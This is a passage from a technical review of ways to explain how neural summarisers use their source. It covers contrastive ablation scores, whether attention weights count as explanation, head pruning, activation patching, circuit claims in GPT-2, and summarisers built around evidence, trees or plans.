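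A contrastive target would come closer to the reader's question. Let *y* be the actual summary and *y*⁺ a version that adds "at a cost of £2.4 million". The model's preference for leaving out the price is

$$G(x) = \log P(y \mid x) - \log P(y^{+} \mid x)$$

and the leave-one-out score of a part *s* becomes *G*(*x*) − *G*(*x*∖*s*). A positive score means that the part favours the omission, and a negative one that it favours including the price. The log probabilities here are totals, not averages per token, because the two summaries differ in length. In the invented figures below, the prompt also contains an instruction to write one short sentence.

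| Removed from the prompt | log P(y) | log P(y⁺) | G | Contrastive score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −8.0 | −13.0 | 5.0 | |
| Sentence 3, the cost | −7.8 | −24.0 | 16.2 | −11.2 |
| Sentence 5, the bus warning | −8.1 | −13.0 | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| The instruction to be brief | −10.0 | −11.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

Under the ordinary target, sentence 3 would score −0.2 and look irrelevant. The contrastive score shows that, as expected, the sentence pushed the model strongly towards including the price, but was outweighed, mainly by the instruction, which accounts for 3.5 of the 5 points. An explanation that scored only the document's sentences would have missed the instruction's effect.

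The result still depends on the wording of *y*⁺, and the cause may lie outside the prompt. If a model's training summaries rarely mention costs, deleting text from the Whitby item will not reveal that.

Instead of writing an alternative, one could have the model generate, say, 50 summaries for each version of the prompt and count how many mention the price in any form. This would also work with models that return only text. But for a 20-sentence article, leave-one-out would require 1,050 summaries to explain one missing fact.

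## What attention heads and internal circuits reveal

Sentences B and C of the bridge document both give the cost, so no deletion can show which one the model used when it had both. Finding out requires evidence from inside the model, and attention weights are the easiest internal numbers to read.

### Why attention looked like a ready-made explanation

A transformer computes attention weights as it generates a summary, so reading them requires no extra runs of the model. The weights for each head at each step add up to 1, so it is easy to shade an article's words by weight and present the result as a picture of what the model used.

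In machine translation, where attention first became popular, an attention map also has an obvious meaning. A model that translates sentence 4 of the Whitby item into French should attend to "bridge" as it writes "pont", and anyone who knows both languages can check this. Such a check is rarely possible for summaries, because a word like "flood-damaged" can compress a whole sentence and most words in an article have no counterpart in the summary. Baan, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2019) chose to study summarisation partly for this reason in *Understanding Multi-Head Attention in Abstractive Summarization*.

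There is also a more general problem, which is that the weights describe only half of what a head does. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, separate the part of a head that determines where it attends from the part that determines what it passes on. At position *i*, the head's output is

$$h_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O$$

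where *a*_ij is the attention weight on position *j*, *x*_j is the vector at that position, and *W*_V and *W*_O are matrices that transform it. Suppose a head gives a full stop a weight of 0.6 and "March" a weight of 0.1, but the transformed vectors have lengths of 0.1 and 5. The full stop then contributes 0.06 and "March" contributes 0.5. A heatmap of the weights would make the full stop look six times as important.

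### The dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if attention explains a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should produce a different prediction. They tested both conditions on models that classify texts or answer questions. Most had an LSTM encoder with a single attention layer on top.

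The first test used Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. The average correlation between attention and gradients was about 0.44 on film reviews, 0.24 on questions about CNN articles, and −0.02 on one set of reasoning puzzles. With an encoder that processes each word separately, the correlations rose to about 0.67, 0.50 and 0.68. So the attention weight at a position seems to correspond less closely to the word there when the encoder mixes information between positions, as a transformer's encoder does in every layer.

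For the second test, Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights by hand and left the rest of the model alone. The model confidently classified one film review as negative, and the heatmap highlighted the word "waste". They found other weights that highlighted "was" and gave practically the same prediction. Shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006. They argued that one can't say "waste" was responsible for the prediction if a heatmap that highlights "was" fits it equally well.

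Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but rejected the conclusion drawn from the altered weights. The components that compute a model's attention are trained together with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace detached the weights from those components and searched for new weights separately for each text, so they had not shown that any trained model would produce those weights. An average film review has 179 tokens and the prediction is a single number, so it is unsurprising that many weightings produce the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected that attention offers one of several possible explanations, and that the existence of another does not make it false.

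The simplest of the tests they then proposed forces the model to weight all positions equally. On a news classification task, this lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, only from 0.964 to 0.960, so attention could explain little there because the model hardly depended on it. On hospital records of diabetes, the score fell further, from 0.775 to 0.706.

A more demanding test trains a complete second model to make the same predictions as the first while attending as differently as possible:

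$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \parallel \alpha_b)$$

Here *ŷ*_a and *ŷ*_b are the two models' predictions and α_a and α_b their attention weights. TVD is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and λ sets how much the difference in attention counts. On film reviews, one such model reached an average Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.405 from the original attention, where the maximum is 0.693, without losing accuracy. This supports Jain and Wallace, although the alternative weights were less extreme than those they found.

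Wiegreffe and Pinter gave different sets of attention weights to a simpler classifier that processes each word in isolation. On film reviews, it scored 0.905 with the original model's weights, 0.863 with equal weights, and 0.700 with weights from a second model trained to attend differently. The original weights evidently pick out words that are useful for the task. But this is weak evidence of faithfulness, because the simpler classifier's success with those words doesn't show that the original model relied on them.

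The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the answer depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, and that their results should worry anyone who wants a single faithful explanation from attention. Other work from 2019 favoured combining attention weights with other information. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) describes an experiment in which Serrano and Smith removed words in order of importance until the classifier changed its decision. Multiplying each weight by its gradient gave a better order than using the weights alone. This makes sense because the gradient reflects how the model uses the head's output.

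### What the heads of a summariser attend to

Neither side had tested summarisation or a transformer with dozens of heads. Baan and colleagues tested both in two studies of the same architecture, beginning with *Do Transformer Attention Heads Provide Transparency in Abstractive Summarization?* (2019). Their summariser, trained on CNN/Daily Mail, had four encoder layers and four decoder layers with eight heads each. One decoder head was dedicated to copying words from the article. They examined the 32 encoder heads and the 32 cross-attention heads, but not the decoder's attention to its own earlier words.

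In heatmaps, some attention heads seemed to focus on places, people or days of the week. But a head that appeared to focus on names in some articles did not do so in another. To avoid relying on hand-picked examples, Baan and colleagues measured three kinds of specialisation over 1,000 articles.

| Pattern | Measure | Strongest results |
|---|---|---|
| Syntactic | KL divergence between the word classes in the article and those the head attends to | Heads that favour nouns or punctuation, with divergences below 0.5 |
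| Named entities | Share of attention on names | Over 0.3 for some heads, while names make up 0.1 of the tokens |
| Positional | How often the largest weight falls on a neighbouring token | At least 80% of the time for six heads |

The positional pattern was by far the clearest. The other patterns were only tendencies, because even the head that attended most to names placed much of its attention on other words.

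The researchers also trained a second model that differed only in its random starting weights. Its ROUGE-1 score was almost the same (38.81 against 38.76), and it had a similar number of positional heads. But it had no head for locations, and the first study found that it had two heads favouring verbs, which the original model lacked. On individual articles, the two models' ROUGE scores differed by an average of eight points. A claim like "this head finds the locations" is therefore true of one trained model at most, and a developer who retrains the summariser has to check it again.

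### Whether a replaceable head was in use

Baan and colleagues tested whether individual attention heads affect the summary by disabling each one in turn and comparing ROUGE-1 over 1,000 summaries. Apart from the copy head, no single head made a statistically significant difference, not even the one that attended to locations. They took this as a strong reason for caution about using attention to explain summaries.

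The caution is justified, but the heads may still have affected the summaries, because ROUGE could easily miss the effect of a location head. If disabling it changed "Whitby" to "Malton", the summary would lose one matching word, and averaging over 1,000 articles would make that loss even smaller. Counting changed place names, or measuring the probability of the original ones, would be more informative. The first study suggested making the location head attend to people instead, to see whether people replaced places in the summary, but left the experiment to future work.

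A second possibility is that other heads compensated for the disabled one. Suppose two heads both carry the month from sentence 4 to the decoder, and either is enough. Disabling one has no effect, but disabling both removes "March" from the summary. This is the same problem as with sentences B and C. Both heads may carry the month in the intact model, and an explanation that names them would then be faithful even though each head is dispensable on its own.

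To see how far the redundancy went, the researchers gave each head a trainable gate and added a penalty for open gates to the training loss:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log P(w_t^*) + \lambda L_C$$

The first term is the usual loss on the reference summary's tokens *w*_t*, and *L*_C approximates the number of gates still open. With λ = 3, the model closed 34 of the 64 gates, yet ROUGE-1 fell only from 38.76 to 38.67 and ROUGE-2 from 17.13 to 16.66. Pruning removed the location head but kept every positional head. In the pruned model, disabling any one of six heads now caused a significant drop.

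That last finding is consistent with the heads having performed overlapping functions. However, the method lets the model retrain as the gates close, so the remaining heads could learn functions that the removed ones had performed. The experiment therefore shows that 30 of these heads are enough for a summariser of this quality, but not that the other 34 were unused in the original model. Voita and colleagues had already pruned most of the heads in a translation model with little loss, so such redundancy isn't unique to summarisation.

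Baan and colleagues also tried to make the heads easier to interpret. Softmax gives every token at least a little weight, so they replaced it with sparsemax, which sets many weights to exactly zero:

$$\mathrm{sparsemax}(z) = \arg\min_{p \in \Delta} \lVert p - z \rVert^2$$

where *z* contains the raw attention scores and Δ is the set of all lists of weights that are non-negative and add up to 1. In the encoder, 97% of the weights could be zero without affecting performance. When the researchers extended sparsemax to all but the top decoder layer, the heads specialised more sharply, and disabling any of nine single heads now lowered ROUGE significantly.

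Pruning could remove 43 heads from the sparse model, more than before, with a ROUGE-1 of 38.45. The removed heads included most of those with syntactic or named-entity patterns. One of the ten remaining encoder heads attended almost exclusively to the word "the". Sparse attention is easier to read, but the remaining heads did not form a set whose roles make sense for summarisation. A zero weight also doesn't prove that a word had no influence, because its information may have reached another position in an earlier layer.

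### Learning which heads to rely on

If some heads reveal the source of a text and others do not, ablation can help tell them apart. Cohen-Wang and colleagues, who also developed ContextCite, take this approach in *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025). Their method, AT2, learns a coefficient θ_h for each head and combines the weights roughly as

$$s_i = \sum_h \theta_h\, a_{h,i}$$

where *a*_{h,i} is the attention that head *h* pays to source token *i* while the model generates the text to be explained. To learn the coefficients, the researchers ablate random sets of tokens in a collection of training examples and record how the model's output changes. Explaining a new output then requires only its attention weights.

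The AT2 paper reports that the method is about as reliable as methods that run new ablations for every example, and several times more efficient. It can work even where a plain average over heads is quite inaccurate. Using its scores to discard unimportant context before a model answered HotpotQA questions improved the answers. This is a practical benefit but, as with the summaries guided by ContextCite, it does not prove faithfulness.

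AT2 uses attention to predict the effects of ablation quickly, so there is no basis for calling it more faithful than the ablations it was trained on. For the bridge document, though, its result may differ from the Shapley values, which divide the credit equally between B and C. If the heads with high coefficients attend to C and not to B while the model writes "£4m", AT2 gives C most of the credit. That would be some evidence that the model used C rather than B, but not proof, because the vectors at C may already contain information from B.

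In question answering, a single attention head can be enough to trace an answer to its source. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) uses one such head in Vicuna, an open LLM. The head's attention falls almost entirely on the answer in the source text. This method suits extractive answers because their words occur in the source. In the Whitby summary, "drivers" has no identical source word to point to.

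Attention averaged over all heads remains a poor guide to how LLMs behave. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) compares cases where a model obeyed an instruction not to use a certain word with cases where it used the word anyway. Where most of the failures occurred, the mention of the forbidden word received 0.011 of the attention in failures and 0.012 in successes, and "Do not" received 0.006 in both. A few decisive heads could still have differed, since averaging would hide them.

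### Tracing a word by patching activations

A more direct way to test a head is to replace what it passes on. Activation patching stores an internal vector from one run of the model and inserts it into another. To trace "March" through a summariser, an investigator could write a second version of the Whitby item that closes the bridge on 1 May. In both runs, the model receives the same beginning of the summary, up to the word "in". Let *d* be the score of "March" minus the score of "May", just before the softmax. The investigator then repeats the May run with one head's output taken from the March run, and calculates

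$$\text{recovery} = \frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{May}}}{d_{\text{March}} - d_{\text{May}}}$$

If *d* is 4 in the March run, −4 in the May run and 2 after patching, the recovery is 6/8, or 0.75. Patching that one head's output is enough to restore three-quarters of the preference for "March". Because the two documents differ only in the month, the result reflects only how the head handles the month.

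The same method could help with B and C. Once patching has identified a head that carries the cost figure, the head's attention weights and transformed vectors in the original run would show which sentence's position it took the figure from. In a decoder-only model, C's vectors can include information from B because C comes after it, so the investigator would also have to check how the figure got into them.

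Patching results can change substantially with the choice of metric and method, according to work by Zhang and Nanda cited in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026). The paper also cites Heimersheim and Nanda's advice to treat patching as evidence that a component contributes under particular conditions, not as a full account of the model's algorithm.

Researchers use patching to find circuits. Testing every connection separately can take thousands of runs, so they often estimate the effects from gradients. According to *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025), one such method needs only two forward runs and one backward run. The same paper says a circuit is usually considered faithful if it is sufficient for the task, meaning that the model still performs the task when researchers corrupt every connection outside the circuit.

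### A claimed summarisation circuit in GPT-2

Mishra (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-like Models on Summarization Tasks*, reports a "summarization circuit" in layers 2, 3 and 5 of GPT-2. The model is OpenAI's smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters and 12 layers of 12 heads. Mishra fine-tuned it on CNN/Daily Mail and compared it with the original on three measures: the KL divergence between their attention weights, the average size of their activations, and the entropy of each head's attention,

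$$H = -\sum_i a_i \log a_i$$

which is low when a head concentrates on a few tokens. Entropy fell in 62% of heads, which Mishra interprets as a shift towards selecting important content.

All three measures show what fine-tuning changed, which may differ from what the model uses to summarise. A head that tracks the preceding word may be equally necessary before and after fine-tuning, so the measures would hardly register it. Some changes may also come from training on a lot of news, or from the fixed format of the training examples, rather than from learning to summarise. Fine-tuning another copy of GPT-2 to continue the same articles would have shown how much of the change was due to summarising, but Mishra reports no such comparison.

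The measures also disagree about where the changes are.

| Evidence in the paper | Location |
|---|---|
| Largest attention divergence in single heads (0.85 and 0.78) | Heads (6,8) and (10,5) |
| Largest attention divergence by layer after full fine-tuning | Layer 2 (0.024), with layer 3 also high |
| Largest fall in entropy (0.47) | Layer 4, head 11 |
| Highest overall activation | Layer 5 |
| Layers with the "most dramatic changes", in the discussion of heads and the conclusions | Layers 5 to 8 |
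| The proposed circuit | Layers 2, 3 and 5 |

If the first number in each pair is the layer, the two heads that changed most are both outside the circuit. The head figures also seem inconsistent with the layer figures, because a head with a divergence of 0.85 would by itself raise the average of its layer's 12 heads to 0.07, about three times the highest layer figure. The layer figures may come from a different calculation, but the paper doesn't explain the gap.

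To test the circuit, Mishra used LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains small matrices added to them. One version applied LoRA in the standard way, and the other applied it only to layers 2, 3 and 5.

| Model | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without fine-tuning | 0.137 | 0.057 | 0.102 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.186 | 0.089 | 0.123 |
| Standard LoRA | 0.148 | 0.050 | 0.105 |
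| LoRA on layers 2, 3 and 5 | 0.182 | 0.079 | 0.119 |

The targeted version did nearly as well as full fine-tuning, with a quarter of the trainable parameters of standard LoRA. But Mishra also raised its learning rate from 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵, halved the batch size from 32 to 16, and trained it for six epochs (passes through the data) instead of ten. On the same data, these settings give the targeted version 20% more weight updates than standard LoRA, and the higher learning rate makes those updates larger. Standard LoRA also had a lower ROUGE-2 than the model without fine-tuning, which suggests that its training had gone badly. These results therefore don't show whether the choice of layers helped. Testing that would require comparing LoRA on all layers, on layers 2, 3 and 5, and on several other sets of three, with the same settings throughout.

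A clear improvement would show that these are good layers to train, but it would not establish a circuit, because training them might work by changing the input to later layers that do the selecting.

The model's summaries were poor. Its ROUGE-1 score of 0.186, or 18.6 on the scale that Baan and colleagues use, is less than half their summariser's score on the same dataset, although differences in set-up make the comparison rough. A mechanism for summarisation is hard to locate in a model that summarises so poorly. Mishra acknowledges that the study includes no causal tracing, for lack of computing resources, and no systematic ablation of neurons, and plans to use activation patching in later work. The paper offers some hypotheses worth testing, such as a head in layer 5 that attends to the opening sentences of paragraphs, but it does not show that a summarisation circuit exists.

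### What causal evidence would require

An investigator would first have to choose a narrower behaviour than summarisation, because selecting the bridge closure, copying "March", replacing "cars" with "drivers" and leaving out the cost may involve quite different components. Copying the month is the easiest to study first, because pairs of articles that differ only in a date are simple to write and the effect is visible in a single token.

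The investigator would then use patching to identify candidate heads and layers on one set of articles, and test them on another. Disabling the candidates together should damage the choice of month much more than disabling equally many other components from similar layers, and keeping only the candidates intact should preserve that choice. The investigator would also have to check that the damage is specific. Removing Baan and colleagues' positional heads might ruin the summaries, but if it ruined any other text as well, the investigator would learn little about summarising. Repeating the search on a model trained from a different random start would show whether the circuit is tied to the task or only to one set of weights.

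Work that comes near this standard mostly concerns much simpler tasks. In *S³martCirc*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2027) search for circuits in GPT-2 and two small LLMs, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 3 1.7B. The tasks are completing a sentence with the right name and supplying the last letter of a three-letter acronym. Their method learns which components to keep and how each one processes information, instead of testing them separately. On acronyms, disabling the circuit it found in GPT-2 reduced accuracy by 97.5%, compared with 54.7% for a circuit found by activation patching, whose results varied widely over three runs. The researchers suggest that patching misses interactions because it evaluates components one by one, which would be a serious weakness in a summariser with as much redundancy as Baan and colleagues found. They evaluate their circuit by removing it and don't test whether it is sufficient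 alone, although the training objective rewards sufficiency. Both tasks also have one short, predictable token as the answer, whereas a summary has dozens of tokens and many acceptable versions.

A circuit can include parts other than attention heads. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, which makes it hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept, such as a place name or a date. An investigator could look for features that are active when the Whitby summariser writes "North Yorkshire", switch them off, and see whether the county disappears from the summary. Switching them off is essential because a feature can be active without affecting the output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026),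 in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, report that by mid-2024 sparse autoencoders could extract features from models with billions of parameters. They also list instability across random seeds among the method's failures, so two autoencoders trained on the same summariser may find different features.

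## Summarisers built to expose their evidence or their steps

A designer can build a summariser that works in readable stages, instead of searching a finished model for the heads or features behind a summary. The idea predates neural summarisers. In *Cut and Paste Based Text Summarization* (2000), Jing and McKeown compared 30 news, medical and legal articles with summaries by professional writers, and found that the writers almost always reused text from the article. They identified six operations that turn article sentences into summary sentences: removing phrases, merging sentences, rearranging the syntax, paraphrasing, making a phrase more general or more specific, and changing the order. For example, one writer shortened a sentence about the V-chip, a device that blocks television programmes, by cutting the opening clause about its release date and the words "new and potentially revolutionary".

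To study more summaries, they wrote a program that traces each summary word to its most likely position in the article. The program assumes, for instance, that neighbouring words in the summary usually come from neighbouring words in the article. In 300 summaries, it classed 19% of the sentences as written from scratch.

Jing and McKeown say they are not claiming that people work this way. Matching the two texts shows one way to get from the article to the summary, but the writer may have used another. Their summariser automated only phrase removal and sentence merging, using a parser, word statistics and handwritten rules, so a developer could look up why it had cut a phrase. Later designs keep the stages but use neural networks to carry them out, so developers can no longer look up the reason for a decision.

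### A generator that reads only the evidence

In *EASE*, Li, Einolghozati and colleagues (2021) built a summariser with two parts. An extractor reads the whole document and selects some of it as evidence, and a generator writes the summary from that evidence alone. The evidence serves as the explanation.

Their starting point is the information bottleneck, a principle for compressing data while keeping what is useful for a task. If *x* is the document, *z* the evidence and *y* the summary, the aim is to minimise

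$$L_{IB} = I(x; z) - \beta\, I(z; y)$$

Here *I* is mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. The evidence should reveal little about the document in general and a lot about the summary. Since these quantities are too hard to compute directly, Li and colleagues train both parts on an approximation:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{m \sim p(m \mid x)}\left[-\log q_\theta(y \mid m \odot x)\right] + \beta \sum_j \mathrm{KL}\left[p_\theta(z_j \mid x),\ \mathrm{Bernoulli}(\pi)\right]$$

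The mask *m* has a 1 for each token the extractor keeps and a 0 for each token it hides, and *m* ⊙ *x* is the masked document. The first term is large when the generator, given only the evidence, assigns the reference summary a low probability. Alone, this term would train the extractor to keep everything, so the second term pulls each token's selection probability towards a budget π, such as 0.3 or 0.5. Here β multiplies the limit on the evidence, whereas in the first formula it multiplied the usefulness of the evidence, so raising it has the opposite effect. Gradients can't pass through a yes-or-no choice, so training uses mask values very close to 0 or 1.

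The second term does not necessarily favour short evidence. With π = 0.5, the setting used for the main results, selection probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 receive the same penalty of 0.37. The length is instead fixed by a rule applied after training, under which the extractor always keeps the highest-scored share π of the document, regardless of how much the summary requires.

The extractor can select either single tokens or whole sentences. Scattered tokens are hard to read, so the sentence version is more useful for explanation. The table gives ROUGE scores on CNN/Daily Mail, and its last three rows use the sentence model trained with a budget of one half.

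| The generator reads | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole article (ordinary BART) | 44.16 | 21.28 | 40.90 |
| Half of the tokens | 43.96 | 20.91 | 40.74 |
| Half of the sentences | 43.98 | 20.95 | 40.78 |
| The three highest-scored sentences | 41.37 | 18.58 | 38.18 |
| The first three sentences | 40.84 | 18.16 | 37.71 |
| Three random sentences | 31.46 | 10.04 | 28.92 |

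Using only half of the sentences in a CNN/Daily Mail article barely lowers the summariser's ROUGE scores, but half an article is a long explanation. The dataset's articles averaged 32 sentences in the ContextCite experiment, so a reader would have to check 16 sentences for a summary of about three. Cutting the evidence to three sentences lowers ROUGE-1 by 2.8 points and leaves the system only half a point ahead of taking the first three sentences of every article. A model trained to use so few sentences might do better. On XSum, whose summaries are more abstractive, even using half of the sentences lowers ROUGE-1 by 3.3 points (from 45.14 to 41.82).

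People also rated summaries of 200 CNN/Daily Mail articles on a scale of 1 to 5. The sentence version scored 4.86 for consistency with the source and 3.80 for covering the key points, compared with 4.89 and 4.13 for BART. The token version covered the key points as well as BART (4.16) but was less consistent with the source (4.77), which Li and colleagues attribute to the model inventing details to fill the gaps between keywords.

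To assess the evidence, the raters judged whether the extractor's three highest-scored sentences were the most important in the article. They gave these sentences 4.45 and the article's first three sentences 4.38. The difference is modest, and the ratings don't measure faithfulness, because a sentence can be important to the article and contribute nothing to the summary. The raters also saw only three sentences, whereas the generator had read half the article, so they judged only a fraction of the explanation.

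### How hidden text can still reach the generator

The encoder mixes surrounding text into a sentence's vectors, so a generator that receives a selected sentence as vectors instead of words can use information from outside that sentence. Given only the vectors for sentence 4 of the Whitby item, for example, it could write "flood-damaged" although the evidence shown to the reader never mentions a flood. Li and colleagues prevent this by encoding the selected text again, separately from the rest.

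With that precaution, if the extractor passes on sentence C of the bridge document and hides B, the generator cannot have read the cost in B. Deletion tests could not establish this. However, B may still have helped C get selected, because an extractor that has read the cost twice may rate it as more important.

Under joint training, the extractor's choice of evidence could also pass information to the generator. Suppose the extractor keeps the bus companies' warning in sentence 5 only when the article mentions a flood. The generator could learn to write "flood-damaged" whenever it receives that warning, even if its evidence doesn't mention a flood. Li and colleagues don't test for such signals, and nothing in their results suggests that they occur. Selecting whole sentences leaves less room for them than selecting tokens, because a token-level extractor can keep or drop individual commas.

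### A tree for every summary sentence

Evidence shows which source text a summary sentence came from, but not how the model turned that text into the summary sentence. Saha, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Summarization Programs*, try to show the steps as well by building each summary sentence as a binary tree. The leaves are document sentences, the root is the summary sentence, and one of three neural modules performs each step between them. The compression module shortens a sentence, the paraphrase module rewords one, and the fusion module merges two. Compression and fusion are fine-tuned versions of BART, and paraphrase is a publicly available model based on PEGASUS.

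An invented tree for the Whitby item could be written as fusion(compression(D2), paraphrase(D4)), where D2 and D4 are sentences 2 and 4.

| Module | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | Sentence 2 | "Floodwater had cracked two of its three piers." |
| Paraphrase | Sentence 4 | "The council will shut the bridge to drivers from 1 March, but people can still cross on foot." |
| Fusion | Both outputs above | "The council will shut the bridge to drivers from 1 March because floodwater cracked two of its piers." |

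The tree shows that "drivers" replaced "cars" in the paraphrase step and that the exception for pedestrians disappeared in the fusion step. It also shows that the fusion module added "because", as the document contains the damage and the closure but no causal link between them. In a real example from Saha and colleagues, a tree shows which step introduced an incorrect "on Monday". Xu and Durrett had to try pairs of source sentences to find which two BART had fused, whereas a tree records the pair.

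No dataset contains such trees, so the researchers use a search to infer them from human summaries. For each summary sentence, the search starts with the four document sentences that share the most words with the whole summary. It applies the modules to these sentences, generating five versions each time and keeping the one closest to the human sentence by ROUGE-L. It then applies the modules to the results, continuing for at most two levels and only while each new sentence is closer to the human sentence than the sentences it came from. The search takes about 30 seconds per article.

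On 1,000 CNN/Daily Mail articles, the sentences at the roots of these trees had a ROUGE-2 of 40.11 against the human summaries, while the document sentences at the leaves had 20.01. Without the fusion module, the root sentences' score fell to 31.30. The modules can get much closer to human summaries than copying can. But the search uses the human summary at every step, so a tree shows a way to approach that summary rather than how its writer produced it. Jing and McKeown had the same reservation about their operations.

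The trees do describe the computation when a model generates them before the summary. Saha and colleagues trained BART to read a document and write the trees, which the modules then execute to produce the summary. Dhaini and colleagues list the method as post-hoc in a table but call it self-explaining in their text, perhaps because the first label suits the search and the second suits the trained summariser.

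The trained summariser performs much worse than ordinary ones. Its better version scores 16.40 in ROUGE-2 on CNN/Daily Mail, compared with 21.29 for BART and 21.55 for PEGASUS. The gap is wider on XSum, where it scores 12.18, compared with 22.27 for BART and 24.56 for PEGASUS. The CNN/Daily Mail summaries also score lower on QuestEval, an automatic measure of consistency with the source (at most 56.88, against 59.15 for BART). Saha and colleagues suggest that errors accumulate as each module passes its output to the next.

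### Whether the steps do what their names say

A tree is misleading if its "compression" module does something other than compress, so two experts checked the 107 steps in the trees of 20 summaries.

| Module | Did what its name says | Also compressed | Also paraphrased | Added unsupported content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | 98% | | 5% | 0% |
| Paraphrase | 90% | 68% | | 4% |
| Fusion | 80% | 86% | 45% | 20% |

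The labels are mostly right but incomplete, since a step labelled "fusion" usually also shortens the text and often rewords it. More seriously, a fifth of the fusion steps did not fuse anything. Saha and colleagues report that the module sometimes uses only one of its two inputs, in which case the tree includes a source sentence that contributed nothing. The checked trees came from the search, which picked each output for its resemblance to a human summary. The modules may perform worse when there is no human summary to compare against.

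Saha and colleagues also tested whether trees help people predict the system's behaviour. Three experts, all co-authors, received 31 documents with the system's summaries and had to guess the trees. They then studied the real trees for 10 other documents and repeated the task on the same 31. The researchers scored each guess by executing the guessed tree and comparing the result with the system's summary. The average ROUGE-2 rose from 62.79 to 66.80. Scores improved on 61% of the documents and fell on 10%.

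Participants had the summary in front of them, so the study did not test whether they could predict it. Their high score before any training suggests that anyone who has both texts can infer much of a tree. The four-point gain may also be partly due to practice, because no comparison group repeated the task without seeing the real trees. The participants also knew the system better than any user would.

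### Writing a plan first

In other designs, the model writes a readable plan before the summary. In *Conditional Generation with a Question-Answering Blueprint* (Narayan, Maynez and colleagues, 2022), the plan, or blueprint, is a list of questions and answers. A blueprint for the Whitby summary might contain "When will the bridge close to cars?", with the answer "1 March", and "What damaged the bridge?", with the answer "floodwater".

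To make training examples, the researchers used a question-writing model to generate many question-answer pairs from each reference summary. They discarded any pair whose answer did not match the one obtained by answering its question from the summary, and kept at most one of the remaining pairs for each claim. The training plans therefore come from finished summaries, not from records of how anyone planned them.

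Nothing in the design confines the summary to its plan. Narayan and colleagues considered generating the summary *s* from the blueprint *b* alone, with probability *p*(*s* | *b*), but decided that this would rely too heavily on the blueprint being complete and correct. Their models use *p*(*s* | *b*, *d*), where *d* is the document, so any detail may bypass the plan. There are three versions:

- **End-to-end:** the model writes the whole blueprint and then the summary.
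- **Multi-task:** the model writes only the answers and then the summary. It writes the questions in a separate run.
- **Iterative:** the model plans and writes one sentence at a time.

All three are built on LongT5, a Google model for long inputs. The datasets are AQuaMuSe (answers to search queries), WikiCatSum (Wikipedia introductions) and SummScreen-FD (summaries of television episodes). The ROUGE scores use a variant of ROUGE-L. The last three rows show the share of question-answer pairs that human judges could not find in the summary.

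| | LongT5 without a plan | End-to-end | Multi-task | Iterative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE, AQuaMuSe | 61.43 | 58.96 | 59.24 | 56.48 |
| ROUGE, WikiCatSum | 41.00 | 39.78 | 42.34 | 39.53 |
| ROUGE, SummScreen-FD | 31.22 | 28.22 | 31.88 | 29.86 |
| Pairs missing, AQuaMuSe | | 6.3% | 13.2% | 5.0% |
| Pairs missing, WikiCatSum | | 2.0% | 5.8% | 2.8% |
| Pairs missing, SummScreen-FD | | 26.6% | 63.0% | 12.0% |

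The multi-task version has the best ROUGE of the three on every dataset but follows its plan least. Its questions cannot have influenced the summary, because the model writes them after it. The iterative version's plan is the most reliable guide to its summary, although the summary still contains some information that the plan lacks. This version scores five ROUGE points lower on AQuaMuSe. On SummScreen-FD, an automatic check judged 21% of the iterative version's summary sentences to be supported by the source, compared with 8% for LongT5 without a plan.

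Narayan and colleagues argue that the blueprint is a comprehensive explanation because an erroneous plan leads to an erroneous summary. Their best evidence comes from editing the plans. When they deleted question-answer pairs whose questions the document could not answer and had the iterative model write again, the share of supported sentences on SummScreen-FD rose from 21% to 24%. In one example, they replaced a question about extinct dog breeds with one about what the Old English Bulldog was bred for, and the new summary answered it. These edits show that the plan influences the text, but showing that it controls the text would require edits that conflict with the document, such as changing "1 March" to "1 May" in the blueprint. If the summary still gave the date as March, the model would have taken it directly from the document.

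A blueprint also doesn't show where in the document an answer came from. *Learning to Plan and Generate Text with Citations*, a 2024 extension of the approach, adds citations and includes a version that copies its plan from questions already generated for the input passages. *Text-Blueprint* (2023) is an interactive tool that lets users inspect and change the questions in a plan. A plan can be useful to a model even if people can't read it. Marfurt (2023), in *Interpretable Representation Learning and Evaluation for Abstractive Summarization*, plans each sentence as an internal vector, which a reader can't inspect as they could a question.

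### Selecting passages before writing

LLMs made it possible to build staged summarisers by prompting, without training each stage. Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, had Google's Gemini summarise sets of documents in three steps. It first copies out relevant passages, often shorter than a sentence. It then groups them, one group for each planned summary sentence. Finally, it writes the sentences one at a time, maximising

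$$p(s_{i+1} \mid s_1, \dots, s_i,\ C_{i+1})$$

where *C*_{i+1} is the group of passages for the next sentence and *s*₁ to *s*_i are the sentences already written. Each group becomes the citation for its sentence.

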